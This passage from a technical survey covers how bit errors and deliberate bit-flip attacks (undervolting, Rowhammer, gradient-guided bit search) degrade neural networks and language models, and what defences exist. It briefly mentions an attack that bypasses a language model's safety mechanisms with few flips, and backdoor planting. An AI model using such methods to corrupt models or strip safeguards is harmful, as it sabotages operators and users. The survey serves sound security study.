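Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as these classifiers, and many of them run in 16-bit floating point. *RangeGuard* reports 100 trials at each error rate, with random flips in BF16 weights and activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, began to lose accuracy on multiple-choice science questions at p = 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻⁹, its accuracy fell to chance in every trial. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was unaffected at 10⁻⁹ and failed in most trials at 10⁻⁷.

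Errors in the exponent bits cause nearly all of this damage. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, errors confined to the sign and mantissa bits had no significant effect below about p = 10⁻⁵. When errors could only hit the top exponent bit, 10 of 100 trials collapsed at p = 10⁻¹¹, which averaged about 1.5 flips per trial.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers, where the errors affected only weights. *RangeGuard* reports about 156 billion activations in a trial of Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 1 billion parameters, so more than 99% of the flips hit activations. A corrupted activation affects only one piece of text, while a corrupted weight affects every text in the trial. The language models' much lower tolerance may partly reflect the number of values they compute, as well as the architectural properties the paper gives as the cause.

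*RangeGuard* also repeats the test with a more realistic mixture of faults, most of which damage 16 or 32 neighbouring bits. The language models' accuracy still dropped sharply at around 10⁻¹⁰, but results varied more between trials. At rates this low, whether faults are clustered seems to matter less than whether any of them hits a high exponent bit.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested floating-point models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, flipping bits only in the parameters. They sorted the faulty outputs into four types: meaningless tokens, mixed languages, fluent text with faulty reasoning, and unfinished answers. In programming tasks, faulty reasoning dominated up to p = 10⁻⁹, and above that rate every faulty output consisted of meaningless tokens. In competition mathematics the change was more gradual, and mixed languages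 and unfinished answers appeared at intermediate rates.

The results at the lowest rates need some caution, because at p = 10⁻¹² a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has a flipped bit in only about one trial in nine. Most of the faulty reasoning at that rate is presumably the model's ordinary mistakes. The collapse at higher rates is much clearer evidence of harm from hardware faults, since the same model has about 110 flips at p = 10⁻⁹.

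Errors in the models' attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the computation, caused meaningless output at bit error rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. The models still gave usable results at a rate of 10⁻⁷ in the embedding table, which converts each input token into a list of numbers. Any one text uses only a few of the table's rows, so many errors there would have no effect.

### Quantised language models

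Networks with integer weights tolerate a much higher error rate. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tests OPT-125M, a small language model, by randomly flipping bits in the 8-bit weights of its linear layers with a probability of 0.03% per bit, which corrupts roughly 200,000 bits. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. An average over a few trials could easily miss such failures, which matter to anyone running many undervolted chips.

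Ordinary 8-bit language models do not work at p = 1%, the rate that the best image classifiers withstood. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, tested ten such models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. Without protection, all had a perplexity of about a million at every error rate tested, from 1% up, even though the experiment injected no errors into their embeddings or output layers. The models below 7 billion parameters used one scale for each tensor, so a few outlying weights could have increased the scale and, with it, the change in weight caused by each flip.

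Both experiments flipped bits in the integer weights but not in the scales. In the tests by Abumandour and colleagues described earlier, 64 random flips anywhere in a block-quantised language model sometimes reduced it to guessing. For those models, that is a p of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the rate in the OPT test. The 16-bit block scales seem likely to be responsible. If so, they limit how much random bit error a model in such a format can tolerate.

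In models with 1-bit weights, each weight is either plus or minus one step, so a flip can only reverse its sign. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* describes tests on two such versions of BERT, a language model that classifies text. BinaryBERT kept its accuracy up to p = 5% with 4-bit activations but only up to about 2% with 8-bit ones. At p = 10% with 8-bit activations, its accuracy was no better than chance. The other model lost 12 percentage points of accuracy at p = 10% with 8-bit activations, 7 with 4-bit and 3.7 with 1-bit. The paper's explanation is that a wrong weight can change the result more when it multiplies an activation with a wider range.

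| Language model | Values exposed to errors | Bit error rate and result |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryBERT, 1-bit weights | Weights | Unharmed up to 2–5% |
| OPT-125M, 8-bit weights | Linear-layer weights | 0.03%: near normal in most trials, severe failure in 5% |
| Ten models, 8-bit weights | Weights except embeddings and output layers | 1%: all fail |
| Models with 1–8 billion parameters, floating point | All parameters | Above 10⁻⁹: faulty code outputs are meaningless |
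| Llama-3.1-8B, BF16 | Weights and activations | 10⁻⁹: guessing in every trial |

The effect of model size depends on whether an experiment fixes the number of flips or the error rate. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that 5,000 flips left a model with 1.5 billion parameters at an accuracy of 0.048 and one with 70 billion at 0.584. The paper treats the flips as an attack, so they may not be comparable with random errors. The larger model also had an error rate 47 times lower, because the same number of flips was spread over more parameters. In undervolted memory, the rate stays the same and a larger model receives more flips. In BF16, the expected number of flips in the weights' top exponent bits is the bit error rate p times the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, this reaches 1 when p is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

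Apart from the binary ones, these language models were not trained to tolerate bit errors. Clipping and error training might help them, but testing this would require training or retraining a very large model. Without such training or error correction, a BF16 model leaves almost no room for undervolting below Vmin. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹ means about 130 wrong bits among the 128 billion that store its weights.

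## Lowering the voltage as an attack

An attacker who can lower a chip's voltage can deliberately cause the faults that an operator risks when saving energy. On an ordinary computer this gives the attacker little advantage, because software usually needs administrator rights to change the voltage, and an attacker with those rights can overwrite a model's weights directly. Undervolting becomes useful where the hardware keeps even the administrator out of a program's memory, or where circuits belonging to different customers share a power supply. Researchers have demonstrated attacks in both settings, but these mostly corrupt calculations and leave the stored weights intact.

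### Timing faults and memory faults

A processor works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, storage elements called flip-flops capture what the logic between them has computed since the previous tick. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition for this to work:

clock period ≥ longest path delay + flip-flop delay + set-up time + a constant.

A flip-flop reliably captures a new value only if the clock period leaves enough time for the signal to cross the slowest stretch of logic (the longest path delay) and then hold steady (the set-up time). A lower voltage lengthens the path delay and a faster clock shortens the period, so either change can make the flip-flop capture the old value instead. Such a timing fault spoils one result, and the next calculation may be correct, whereas a flipped memory cell returns the wrong bit until the program writes to it again.

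Timing faults also tend to hit the high bits, which affect a number's value most. When a circuit adds two numbers, the high bits have to wait for carries from the low ones. *GAVINA* (Fornt, Fontova-Musté et al., 2025) found that these bits were much more likely to be wrong. *ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi et al., 2018) simulated an accelerator modelled on Google's TPU. At 85% of the rated voltage, one multiply-and-add operation in 10,000 went wrong, yet the root-mean-square error in one layer of a digit classifier was 34 times the layer's average output. Accuracy fell sharply at error rates as low as 0.1%.

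*Faults That Fortify* (2026), a paper on GPU undervolting, argues that mild faults may act as harmless noise and even make a network more robust. This seems plausible for errors as large as those in the simulation only if they are very rare.

Whether logic or memory fails first depends on how the chip distributes power. If the two have separate supplies, whoever sets the voltages can choose which fails. Salami and colleagues lowered only the supply of their FPGAs' memory blocks, so stored bits failed. Fornt and colleagues instead designed an accelerator that lowers its arithmetic array to 0.35 V, too low for its clock speed, while keeping its memories at 0.40 V, where they still work correctly.

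When logic and memory share a supply, a slower clock lets the logic work at a lower voltage but does not prevent destructive reads in the memory. Logic should therefore fail first at high clock speeds and memory at low ones.

Experiments on Intel processors partly support this. In every machine that Murdock, Oswald and colleagues tested in *Plundervolt* (2020), the core and its caches shared one voltage supply. In *V0LTpwn* (2019), Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues found the same bit flips when their test program bypassed the caches, so the flips arose in the core. At the lowest clock speeds, they saw almost no silent flips, only errors that the processor could recover from. This could happen if memory fails before logic, but Kenjar and colleagues attribute it to the limited range of voltages that software can set.

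### Attacks on general-purpose processors

Three of the best-known attacks target isolated environments, which protect a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In each, the attacker controls the operating system, and through it the processor's voltage or clock, but cannot read the protected program's memory.

Tang and colleagues attacked TrustZone, the isolated environment on ARM processors, in a Nexus 6 phone. They caused faults by briefly raising the clock speed of one core. Their target was an encryption program that they had loaded for the test and that processes data in ten rounds. Of about 360 faults, more than 60% affected exactly one round, and over half of those corrupted exactly one byte. The team needed 20 attempts on average to get a fault that narrowed the secret key to 3,650 candidates. In a second attack, they made the phone load self-signed code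 into TrustZone.

*Plundervolt* and *V0LTpwn* lowered the voltage of Intel processors to attack SGX, Intel's isolated environment. SGX encrypts and authenticates its memory, so a Rowhammer flip there halts the machine. Lowering the voltage causes timing faults that corrupt a result before it reaches memory, so SGX encrypts and authenticates the wrong value.

Murdock and colleagues caused errors in multiplications but not in additions or simple bitwise operations, probably because a multiplier has longer signal paths. The errors usually flipped one to five neighbouring bits or all the highest bits. Errors in the processor's encryption instructions always flipped a single bit in one of two bytes, and the team recovered a full encryption key within minutes.

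Kenjar and colleagues found errors in vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. In a small test program, up to 99% of runs took a branch that should have been impossible. The usable range of voltages was narrow, about 5 millivolts above the point where the system became unstable.

None of these experiments ran a neural network or changed a stored weight. Murdock and colleagues mention machine learning as a type of program that does so many multiplications that checking each one would add a lot of computation. A fault while a program was preparing the model could cause a wrong result to be stored in memory as a weight, but the experiments did not test this.

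The phone's vendors reproduced the fault within three weeks and began working on mitigations. Intel (2019) rated the SGX vulnerability "high", listed sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and several Xeon families as affected, and released firmware updates. According to a statement quoted by Murdock and colleagues, the update can disable the software interface for changing the voltage, and SGX then reports to remote users whether the interface is disabled. Intel considers the problem a vulnerability only when SGX is enabled. Intel's *2019.2 IPU* (2019), a separate advisory on Xeon Scalable server processors, describes a flaw in their voltage interface that could let a privileged user cause a denial of service.

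Disabling the interface does not stop someone with physical access. Murdock and colleagues point out that the link between the processor and its voltage regulator appears to have no authentication.

### Attacks on chips that run neural networks

In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked image classifiers on three NVIDIA GPUs. They assumed an attacker who controls a cloud server's management software and the GPU's voltage and frequency settings, but cannot access the customer's memory. The faults changed the classifiers' intermediate values but not their weights.

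Faults at arbitrary moments lowered the accuracy of four networks by only 1.9% to 6.8%. Qiu and colleagues then searched for the intermediate values that mattered most and timed the faults to hit them. Accuracy fell by 64.5% on average, and 67.9% of attempts to make a small digit classifier give a particular wrong answer succeeded. The search uses gradients computed through the trained network, so the attacker would need a copy of the model or a close substitute, which is a demanding requirement when the attacker can't access the customer's memory.

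On an FPGA, an attacker may not need control of the voltage settings at all. Cloud providers can divide one FPGA among several customers, whose circuits are separate but draw power from the same network. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022), a survey of the security problems this creates, gives the basic relation:

voltage drop = current × impedance of the power network.

A circuit that suddenly draws a large current therefore lowers the voltage for its neighbours too.

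Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021), in *DeepStrike*, tested this on a development board that stood in for a cloud FPGA. The victim was a digit classifier with 8-bit values and an accuracy of 96.17%. The attacker's circuit took up 15% of the chip's logic slices and caused voltage drops lasting 10 nanoseconds each. It also contained a delay sensor, which measures how fast signals travel and so tracks the voltage. Each type of layer produced a recognisable pattern in the sensor's readings, which the attacker used to time the voltage drops.

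Striking the second convolutional layer 4,500 times reduced accuracy by up to 14%. The same number of strikes at random times did less damage. The faults occurred in the arithmetic units, and the victim and attacker shared no memory blocks. Luo and colleagues say that an attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters cannot target the calculation for a specific weight.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What went wrong | Finest control shown |
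|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, phone | Operating system | Encryption | One byte in one round |
| Murdock and colleagues, Intel processors | Operating system | Multiplication and encryption | Often the same flipped bits each time |
| Kenjar and colleagues, Intel processors | Operating system | Vector instructions | Stable byte positions on each core |
| Qiu and colleagues, GPUs | Cloud management software | Intermediate values of a network | Timing aimed at selected values |
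| Luo and colleagues, FPGA | A circuit on the same chip | Arithmetic of a network | One layer |

Luo and colleagues also list earlier FPGA attacks that came closer to the weights, including one that disturbed them during loading. They consider most of this work impractical because it assumes the attacker knows the model and details such as where its parameters are in memory.

### A chosen error rate without chosen positions

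An attacker who undervolts a chip to cause arithmetic errors can partly control where they occur by timing the faults. A network computes its layers in a fixed order, so the moment of a fault determines which values it can affect. This is why well-timed faults did much more damage in both the GPU and the FPGA experiments. It also partly answers the objection that undervolting lets an attacker choose how many errors occur but not where.

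The argument is stronger for stored bits. A short voltage drop might affect only the weights that the chip is reading at that moment, but manufacturing variation still determines which of their bits fail, so the attacker has too little control to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

The attacker also has only partial control over the error rate. On one Intel processor, Murdock and colleagues needed about a billion multiplications to see a fault at 130 millivolts below the normal voltage, but only 500,000 at 146 millivolts below. At 161 millivolts below, the machine crashed before they saw any fault. The voltage an attacker needs also depends on temperature. Another processor failed at 250 millivolts below normal at 47 °C, but needed a drop of 270 millivolts at 39 °C.

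Crashes also limit the damage to stored bits. The undervolted FPGA boards stopped working below 0.54 V, and at that voltage about 0.06% of the memory's bits were wrong. Judging by the tests at p = 0.05% described earlier, that error rate would ruin an 8-bit image classifier with a single range for all its weights but barely affect one with a range for each layer. Language models in 16-bit floating point fail at far lower error rates. An attacker who only wants to make such a model useless would not need to choose which bits to flip, although crashing the machine might achieve much the same thing.

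### An attacker who has profiled the chip

Low-voltage faults mostly recur at the same positions within a chip, so an attacker who had tested the memory beforehand could predict many of them. Researchers have already exploited this kind of predictability in calculations. Kenjar and colleagues found that flips stayed in the same byte positions on a given core, but that these positions differed between cores. Murdock and colleagues predicted which bits of a multiplication would flip, and used the wrong result to make a protected program read data they had supplied.

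No published attack appears to use a map of weak cells to corrupt selected bits of stored weights by undervolting. Kim and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues combined measured fault maps with real networks, but they did so to make the networks tolerate the faults. Their work shows that the prediction is feasible, but not that an attacker could get the flips an attack needs.

If 0.06% of bits fail, the chance that one particular bit of a model is among them is about 1 in 1,700. The chance that three particular bits all fail is about 1 in 5 billion if faults are independent. The attacker could improve these odds by finding other bits that would serve the same purpose, or by influencing where the model is stored in memory.

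Even then, other bits would fail too. In a network with a million 8-bit weights, an error rate of 0.06% means about 4,800 wrong bits, so three useful flips would come with thousands that the attacker did not select. The attacker cannot adjust the voltage to get the useful flips without the others, because each step down keeps the existing faults and adds new ones. By profiling the memory, the attacker can learn what each voltage will do to the model, but there are few voltages to choose from. In the FPGA experiments, the seven settings from 0.60 V to 0.54 V, 10 millivolts apart, would give only seven fault patterns, apart from small variations between reads.

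The attacker would also have to profile the same physical cells that later hold the weights, at a similar temperature. In the FPGA attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker's circuit had no access to the victim's memory blocks.

### Detecting the faults

Hardware can detect timing faults where they occur. The accelerator that Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues simulated captures each result twice, the second time half a clock period later, and treats any difference as an error. It then uses the later, correct value and skips the next multiply-and-add operation to make up the time. This kept the networks accurate even when more than 10% of operations had timing errors. The method does not detect a wrong weight, because arithmetic on a wrong weight can finish on time.

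*Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) uses delay sensors to detect both kinds of fault. Wrong weights or faulty logic change the activity inside the network, which changes how much current the chip draws and therefore its voltage. A small detector circuit compares the sensor readings with thresholds learned from normal and faulty runs, and combines the results from several images before raising an alarm. The sensors rely on the same physical effect that Luo and colleagues used to time their attack.

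The tests covered three image classifiers with 1-bit weights on two FPGA boards. The detector found over 99% of the faults in most tests, without false alarms, when it combined enough images. At 30 images per second, it needed 0.10 to 0.23 seconds when 10% of the weights were wrong. When 1% were wrong, it needed 1 to 1.4 seconds for the two digit classifiers. It could not detect faults in 1% of the traffic-sign classifier's weights within an acceptable time, but those faults lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

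Meyers and colleagues injected the memory faults by rewriting weights and the logic faults with added circuits, both at normal voltage. An undervolting attack would also shift the sensor readings directly. The experiment cannot show whether that shift would make the attack easier to notice or invalidate the learned thresholds.

The detector is also unproven against small numbers of flips. The larger digit classifier has about 334,000 weights, so even the lowest fault rate tested, 1%, means over 3,300 wrong weights. An attack that needs only a few dozen well-chosen flips would be far below that level.

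## How bit-flip attacks choose their bits

An attacker who undervolts a chip has little control over which stored bits fail. Researchers who study targeted bit flips usually ignore hardware constraints and look for the few flips that would do the most damage. They can't try every combination, because an 8-bit network with 11 million weights has about 4 quadrillion pairs of bits. Most attacks therefore narrow the search with gradients, which training also uses to adjust the weights.

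### The progressive bit search

In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published an attack on 8-bit networks that many later attacks build on. It uses progressive bit search, which *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail.

The attacker needs the network and a small batch of labelled examples. The loss on that batch measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Because a stored integer is a sum of bit values, the gradient for a weight also yields one for each of its bits:

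gradient for bit k = gradient for the weight × scale × 2^k,

with a minus sign for the top bit, whose value is negative.

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.098 is stored as 25, or 00011001. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit as the weight falls, flipping the sign bit lowers the weight by 0.504, for a predicted rise in the loss of about 1. Flipping bit 4 from 1 to 0 lowers the weight by 0.063, for a predicted rise of 0.13. Bit 6 has a larger gradient than bit 4, but it holds a 0. Flipping it would raise the weight and reduce the loss, so the search skips it.

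In each round, the search tests the best candidate bit in each layer by flipping it, measuring the actual loss on the batch and restoring the bit. It then keeps the one flip that raised the loss most. The next round starts from the damaged network, and the search stops when accuracy is no better than guessing.

The trial flips are necessary because a gradient describes only small changes, while flipping a sign bit moves a weight across half its range. Testing every bit would take far too long, so the search usually tests one bit per layer. *ZeBRA* (2021), which describes a later attack, reports that the search tends to pick the top bits of small weights. Such a flip can turn a stored 0 into −128.

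The best-known result is for ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights. An attack that flipped 13 of the network's roughly 93 million bits cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The same contrast appears in much newer models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked 8-bit models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One 7-billion-parameter model completed 88% of a set of simulated tasks before any bits were flipped. After three chosen flips it completed none in 50 attempts, while after 300 random flips it completed 80%.

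An attacker needs large flips in weights that matter to the output. In a related model, Gao and colleagues made 100 flips selected for size alone, and the robot's movements shifted by only about 0.004, on a scale where a normal movement measures 0.8. Three flips chosen by gradient ranking shifted them by 0.83. Models that build up each movement over several small steps were much harder to break, taking roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips.

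Random errors can also hit damaging bits, but they rarely do. About 5% of the random trials on OPT-125M described earlier ended in severe failure, and *Rotated Robustness* identifies single bits that can cause such a failure.

### Gradient ascent with a limit on flips

While the progressive search adds flips a few at a time, Stutz and colleagues repeatedly adjust the whole set of flips using projected gradient ascent. Their attack starts from a copy of the network with a random number of flipped bits, up to the limit ε. Each step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then rounds them back to integers.

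The result usually differs from the original in too many bits, so the attack uses a projection step to bring it back within the limit. This step keeps only the ε weights that changed most, and within each only the most significant changed bit. A flip that looked useful early on can be dropped later, when another weight has changed more.

Stutz and colleagues ran both attacks on their CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives the highest test error that each attack reached.

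| Network and number of flips | Progressive bit search | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation only, 160 | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Robust quantisation only, 320 | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| With clipping at 0.05, 160 | 14.8% | 20.5% |
| With clipping at 0.05, 320 | 25.0% | 60.8% |

Gradient ascent alone does not explain this advantage. A plain, untargeted version that could alter any weight raised the unprotected network's error to only 8.5% with 320 flips, whereas the progressive search reached 89%.

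Stutz and colleagues got their strong results from three additions. They ran a version of the attack that pushes every image towards one wrong class, which is easier to optimise for, and versions confined to the first or last layer. They also took the worst of 80 attempts with various settings, compared with five for the progressive search.

On the clipped network, attacking only the first layer gave an error of 60.8%, while attacking all layers gave at most 35.2%. The attack on all layers could have chosen the same first-layer flips, so its search evidently missed them. Robustness measured against chosen flips is therefore an upper bound, since a better search may find a more damaging set.

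### Loss of accuracy and targeted misclassification

The attacks described so far aim to make a network useless. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants particular wrong answers, ideally without changing the network's other answers. *T-BFA* adapts the progressive search to three such goals by changing the loss. The first goal is to make the network assign every image to one class. The second is to make it assign only the images of one class to another. The third is the same as the second, but the loss also rewards correct answers on all other images, to make the attack harder to notice.

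Rakin and colleagues tested all three on an 8-bit ResNet-18 that was 69.2% accurate on ImageNet, with geese as the wrong answer.

| Goal | Average flips | Images misclassified as intended | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images become geese | 32.6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Hens become geese | 16.7 | 100% | 32.1% |
| Hens become geese, other answers preserved | 27.3 | 100% | 59.5% |

Even the stealthy version lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, which an operator who monitors the model might notice. The evidence is also limited to one pair of classes, and the 100% success rates are based on 25 test images of hens.

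Abumandour and colleagues call an attack "targeted" only if it leaves other inputs unaffected. By their definition, an attack that sends every image to one class is untargeted, because it ruins the whole network. For ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack took about 5 flips on average over the ten possible target classes, against 28 for the original search. But on ImageNet it took more flips than the 13 of the 2019 result, so aiming at one class does not always reduce the number of flips needed.

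*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) describes an attack that changes the network's output for only one specific input, such as a particular face in a recognition system. The attack chooses bits by solving a single optimisation problem instead of ranking candidates. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) extends this approach to any input that carries a trigger pattern.

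An attacker can target more kinds of behaviour in language models. *TFL* describes the attacks PrisonBreak, which bypasses a model's safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 bit flips, and SilentStriker, which makes the answers wrong but keeps the text fluent.

### What the attacker has to know and control

These results depend on a generous set of assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the search depends on it |
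|---|---|
| The attacker knows the weights | The gradients are valid only for the network's actual weights |
| The attacker has test data | The search measures the loss on examples |
| Every bit is within reach | The most damaging bit could be anywhere in the model |
| Bits can flip in either direction | Some useful flips go from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0 |
| Exactly the selected bits flip | The search chooses each flip to work with the others |
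| The weights have not changed since the search | The same flips may do something else to a retrained network |

The first assumption is easy to meet for an open model, because anyone can download its weights. For a private model, Rakin and colleagues argue that an attacker could steal the weights through side channels, which reveal data through effects such as timing.

The need for test data is a weaker obstacle. *ZeBRA* works without real test data, and Gao and colleagues needed only one recorded moment of a robot's task to find three bit flips that disabled the model.

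The bits an attacker can flip, and the direction in which they flip, depend on the memory. Some later attacks, such as *DeepHammer* (2020), search only among bits that can flip in the required direction. An attacker who cannot use the best bits can often find substitutes. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests a defence that protects the exact bits the attack selected, and the attack still succeeds more than 90% of the time in every model.

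Protecting whole layers worked better in one of the robot models, where the damaging bits were numerous but concentrated in a few places. Gao and colleagues shielded an early layer containing 3.1% of the weights, then repeated the search over the rest. After 100 new flips, the robot still completed 60% of its tasks.

The last assumption fails when an operator keeps training a deployed model. In tests by Abumandour and colleagues, 50 further rounds of training changed up to 40% of a network's 8-bit weights. Some damaging positions may survive such changes. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) searches language models for single damaging bits, then flips the same positions in models that combine those language models with image input. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations tested. Adding image input often involves retraining the language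 model, but the result would be less surprising where its weights stayed the same.

Abumandour and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions with an attack they call CoarseHammer. It targets the fragile high-precision tensors described earlier, and any flip inside one of them is enough. The attacker must know the model's architecture but not its weights, and needs no test data.

CoarseHammer reduces ten image, speech and language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, assuming every bit it picks flips. For each model, the median successful run took 24 flips or fewer. In four of the smaller networks the median was 2 to 4, while the progressive search needed 6 to 19 flips with full knowledge of the weights. That search presumably ranked only the bits of the 8-bit weights, not the biases.

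### Training against chosen flips

An ordinary network's tolerance of random bit errors is almost no guide to its tolerance of chosen ones. In the 5.5-million-weight classifier of Stutz and colleagues, random errors at p = 0.05% corrupt about 22,000 bits, yet the test error with robust quantisation was still 5.1%. With 320 chosen flips, a network of the same design did no better than guessing.

Stutz and colleagues tried to train networks to withstand errors with adversarial bit error training, which looks for the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker could cause with up to ε flips. Each training step runs a short attack on the current weights, with up to 160 flips in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and uses those flips where random-error training would use random ones. This is practical because a step of the attack's gradient ascent takes at most 0.2 seconds, however many flips it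 allows, while a round of the progressive search takes one to two seconds.

Chosen bit flips can make the loss ten or a hundred times as large, so the software has to limit the size of each correction to keep training stable.

The next table gives the worst test error on CIFAR-10 across all the gradient-ascent attacks. Without bit errors, each network has a test error of about 5%.

| Network | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
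|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation only | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| With clipping at 0.05 | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| With clipping and random errors | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| With clipping and adversarial errors | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

The paper's main result is an error of 26.22% with 320 flips, compared with more than 90% for the unprotected network. That is a large improvement, although the network still makes almost five times as many mistakes as it does in error-free memory. Adversarial training has a clear lead only at 320 flips. Training with random errors did slightly better against 160 or 480 flips, and no method left a usable network against 640.

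Stutz and colleagues found this surprising, because training an image classifier on random noise generally gives little protection against deliberately altered images. They point to the number of errors, since random-error training at p = 2% exposes the network to about 880,000 flips at a time, 110,000 of them in top bits, while the attacker can flip at most 640 bits. The redundancy that clipping creates should also help against either kind of error.

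The benefit varies by task. For handwritten digits, clipping alone was almost useless, with an error of 85% after 80 flips. Adding random errors during training cut that to 10%, but the error rose to 81% after 240 flips. Adversarial training kept the error at 240 flips to 42%, or 31% when the training attacks aimed at specific wrong classes. On TinyImageNet, all three methods failed at 240 flips.

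Architecture can also cancel the benefit. A clipped CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation had an error of 89% after 160 flips from the progressive search, compared with 15% for the version that normalises each image separately. Batch normalisation also made networks less tolerant of random errors.

### The binarisation defence

Binarisation trains a network with 1-bit weights, as in the binary language models described earlier, so that no flip can turn a small weight into a large one. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this defence and a milder version called piece-wise clustering, which keeps 8-bit weights but trains them to gather around one positive and one negative value. This leaves few small weights for the search to exploit.

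Zhezhi He and colleagues tested the defence against the progressive bit search. Reducing ResNet-20 to guessing took 19.3 times as many flips as it did without the defence, and VGG-11, another image classifier, took 480 times as many. The binarised ResNet-20 took 541 flips, a figure that Stutz and colleagues quote.

*T-BFA* appeared a few months later and shared several authors with the earlier work. Its attack that makes the network classify all images as one class broke the binarised ResNet-20 with an average of 35.5 flips. Changing the loss function removed most of the apparent protection, so the original test had measured how poorly one search method worked on binary weights.

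Binarisation still helped. The same attack needed only 5.2 flips to break the 8-bit network and almost seven times as many to break the binary one, but binarisation lowered accuracy in error-free memory by 3.7 percentage points. Clustering helped much less, raising the number of flips only from 5.2 to 5.6. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* reports a somewhat larger benefit from clustering, and from doubling a network's width, but its attack still succeeded every time.

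Binary weights can also limit how many bits an attacker is able to flip. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) tests them against a backdoor attack that can flip at most one bit in each page of memory. A binarised model takes up far fewer pages than an 8-bit one, so the attacker had too few flips to plant the backdoor. The paper cautions that faults without this physical limit might still get past the defence.

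## Which cells Rowhammer can flip

In real memory, Rowhammer usually flips only a small share of the cells, and manufacturing largely determines which ones. An attacker is therefore limited to the flips that are possible on a particular device, but most searches for damaging bits treat every stored bit as available.

### How a row disturbs the cells beside it

Each row of DRAM cells has a wordline, a wire that carries a high voltage while the row is open, connecting the row's capacitors to their bitlines. In modern chips, cells from adjacent rows are paired, and each pair shares a small region of silicon. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) distinguishes two wordlines beside any cell. The neighbouring wordline controls the other cell in the pair, and the passing wordline only runs past the shared region.

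The neighbouring and passing wordlines disturb the victim cell in opposite ways. While the neighbouring wordline is high, tiny defects near it called charge traps capture electrons. When the wordline goes low, the traps release the electrons, and some drift into the victim cell. Electrons carry negative charge, so the cell's voltage falls a little each time, until a charged cell reads as empty. The passing wordline pulls electrons out of the victim cell while it is high, and some don't return afterwards. This raises the cell's voltage until an empty cell reads as charged.

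If a charged cell stands for 1, the neighbouring wordline causes 1-to-0 flips and the passing wordline causes 0-to-1 flips. Some parts of a chip use the opposite convention, so the direction of a flip in the data also depends on where the cell is.

Because the pairs alternate, each row's wordline is the neighbouring wordline for half of the cells in the next row and the passing wordline for the other half. When researchers hammered one row at a time in commercial DDR4 modules, the results closely matched this arrangement. Flips in the two directions always occurred at separate, alternating positions, and the pattern repeated every 64 or 512 bits. Hammering the row on the victim's other side reversed the direction at each position.

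The few cells that flip early have an unusually efficient trap beside them, according to Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model for Understanding, Evaluating, and Mitigating DRAM Read*. Most cells have no such trap and withstand many more activations. Luo and colleagues built a model on this distinction and fitted it to 24 DDR4 modules and one stack of high-bandwidth memory. It predicted the number of activations before the first flip to within 15% in 94% of new measurements. The model describes how a row's weakest cells behave, but an attacker can't use it to find them on an untested chip.

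Keeping a row open for a long time can also flip bits in the rows beside it. This related fault, RowPress, needs far fewer activations than Rowhammer. In the DDR4 tests, it caused only 1-to-0 flips under normal operating conditions, mainly in cells that Rowhammer had not flipped in that direction. Which cells can flip therefore depends on how the memory is accessed as well as on the chip.

### A race against refresh

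An attacker has to reach the Rowhammer threshold, the number of activations that causes the first flip, before the victim row's next refresh. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives about 45 nanoseconds as the typical minimum time between two activations in the same bank. At that rate, a 64-millisecond refresh window allows about 1.4 million activations, and a 32-millisecond window allows half as many.

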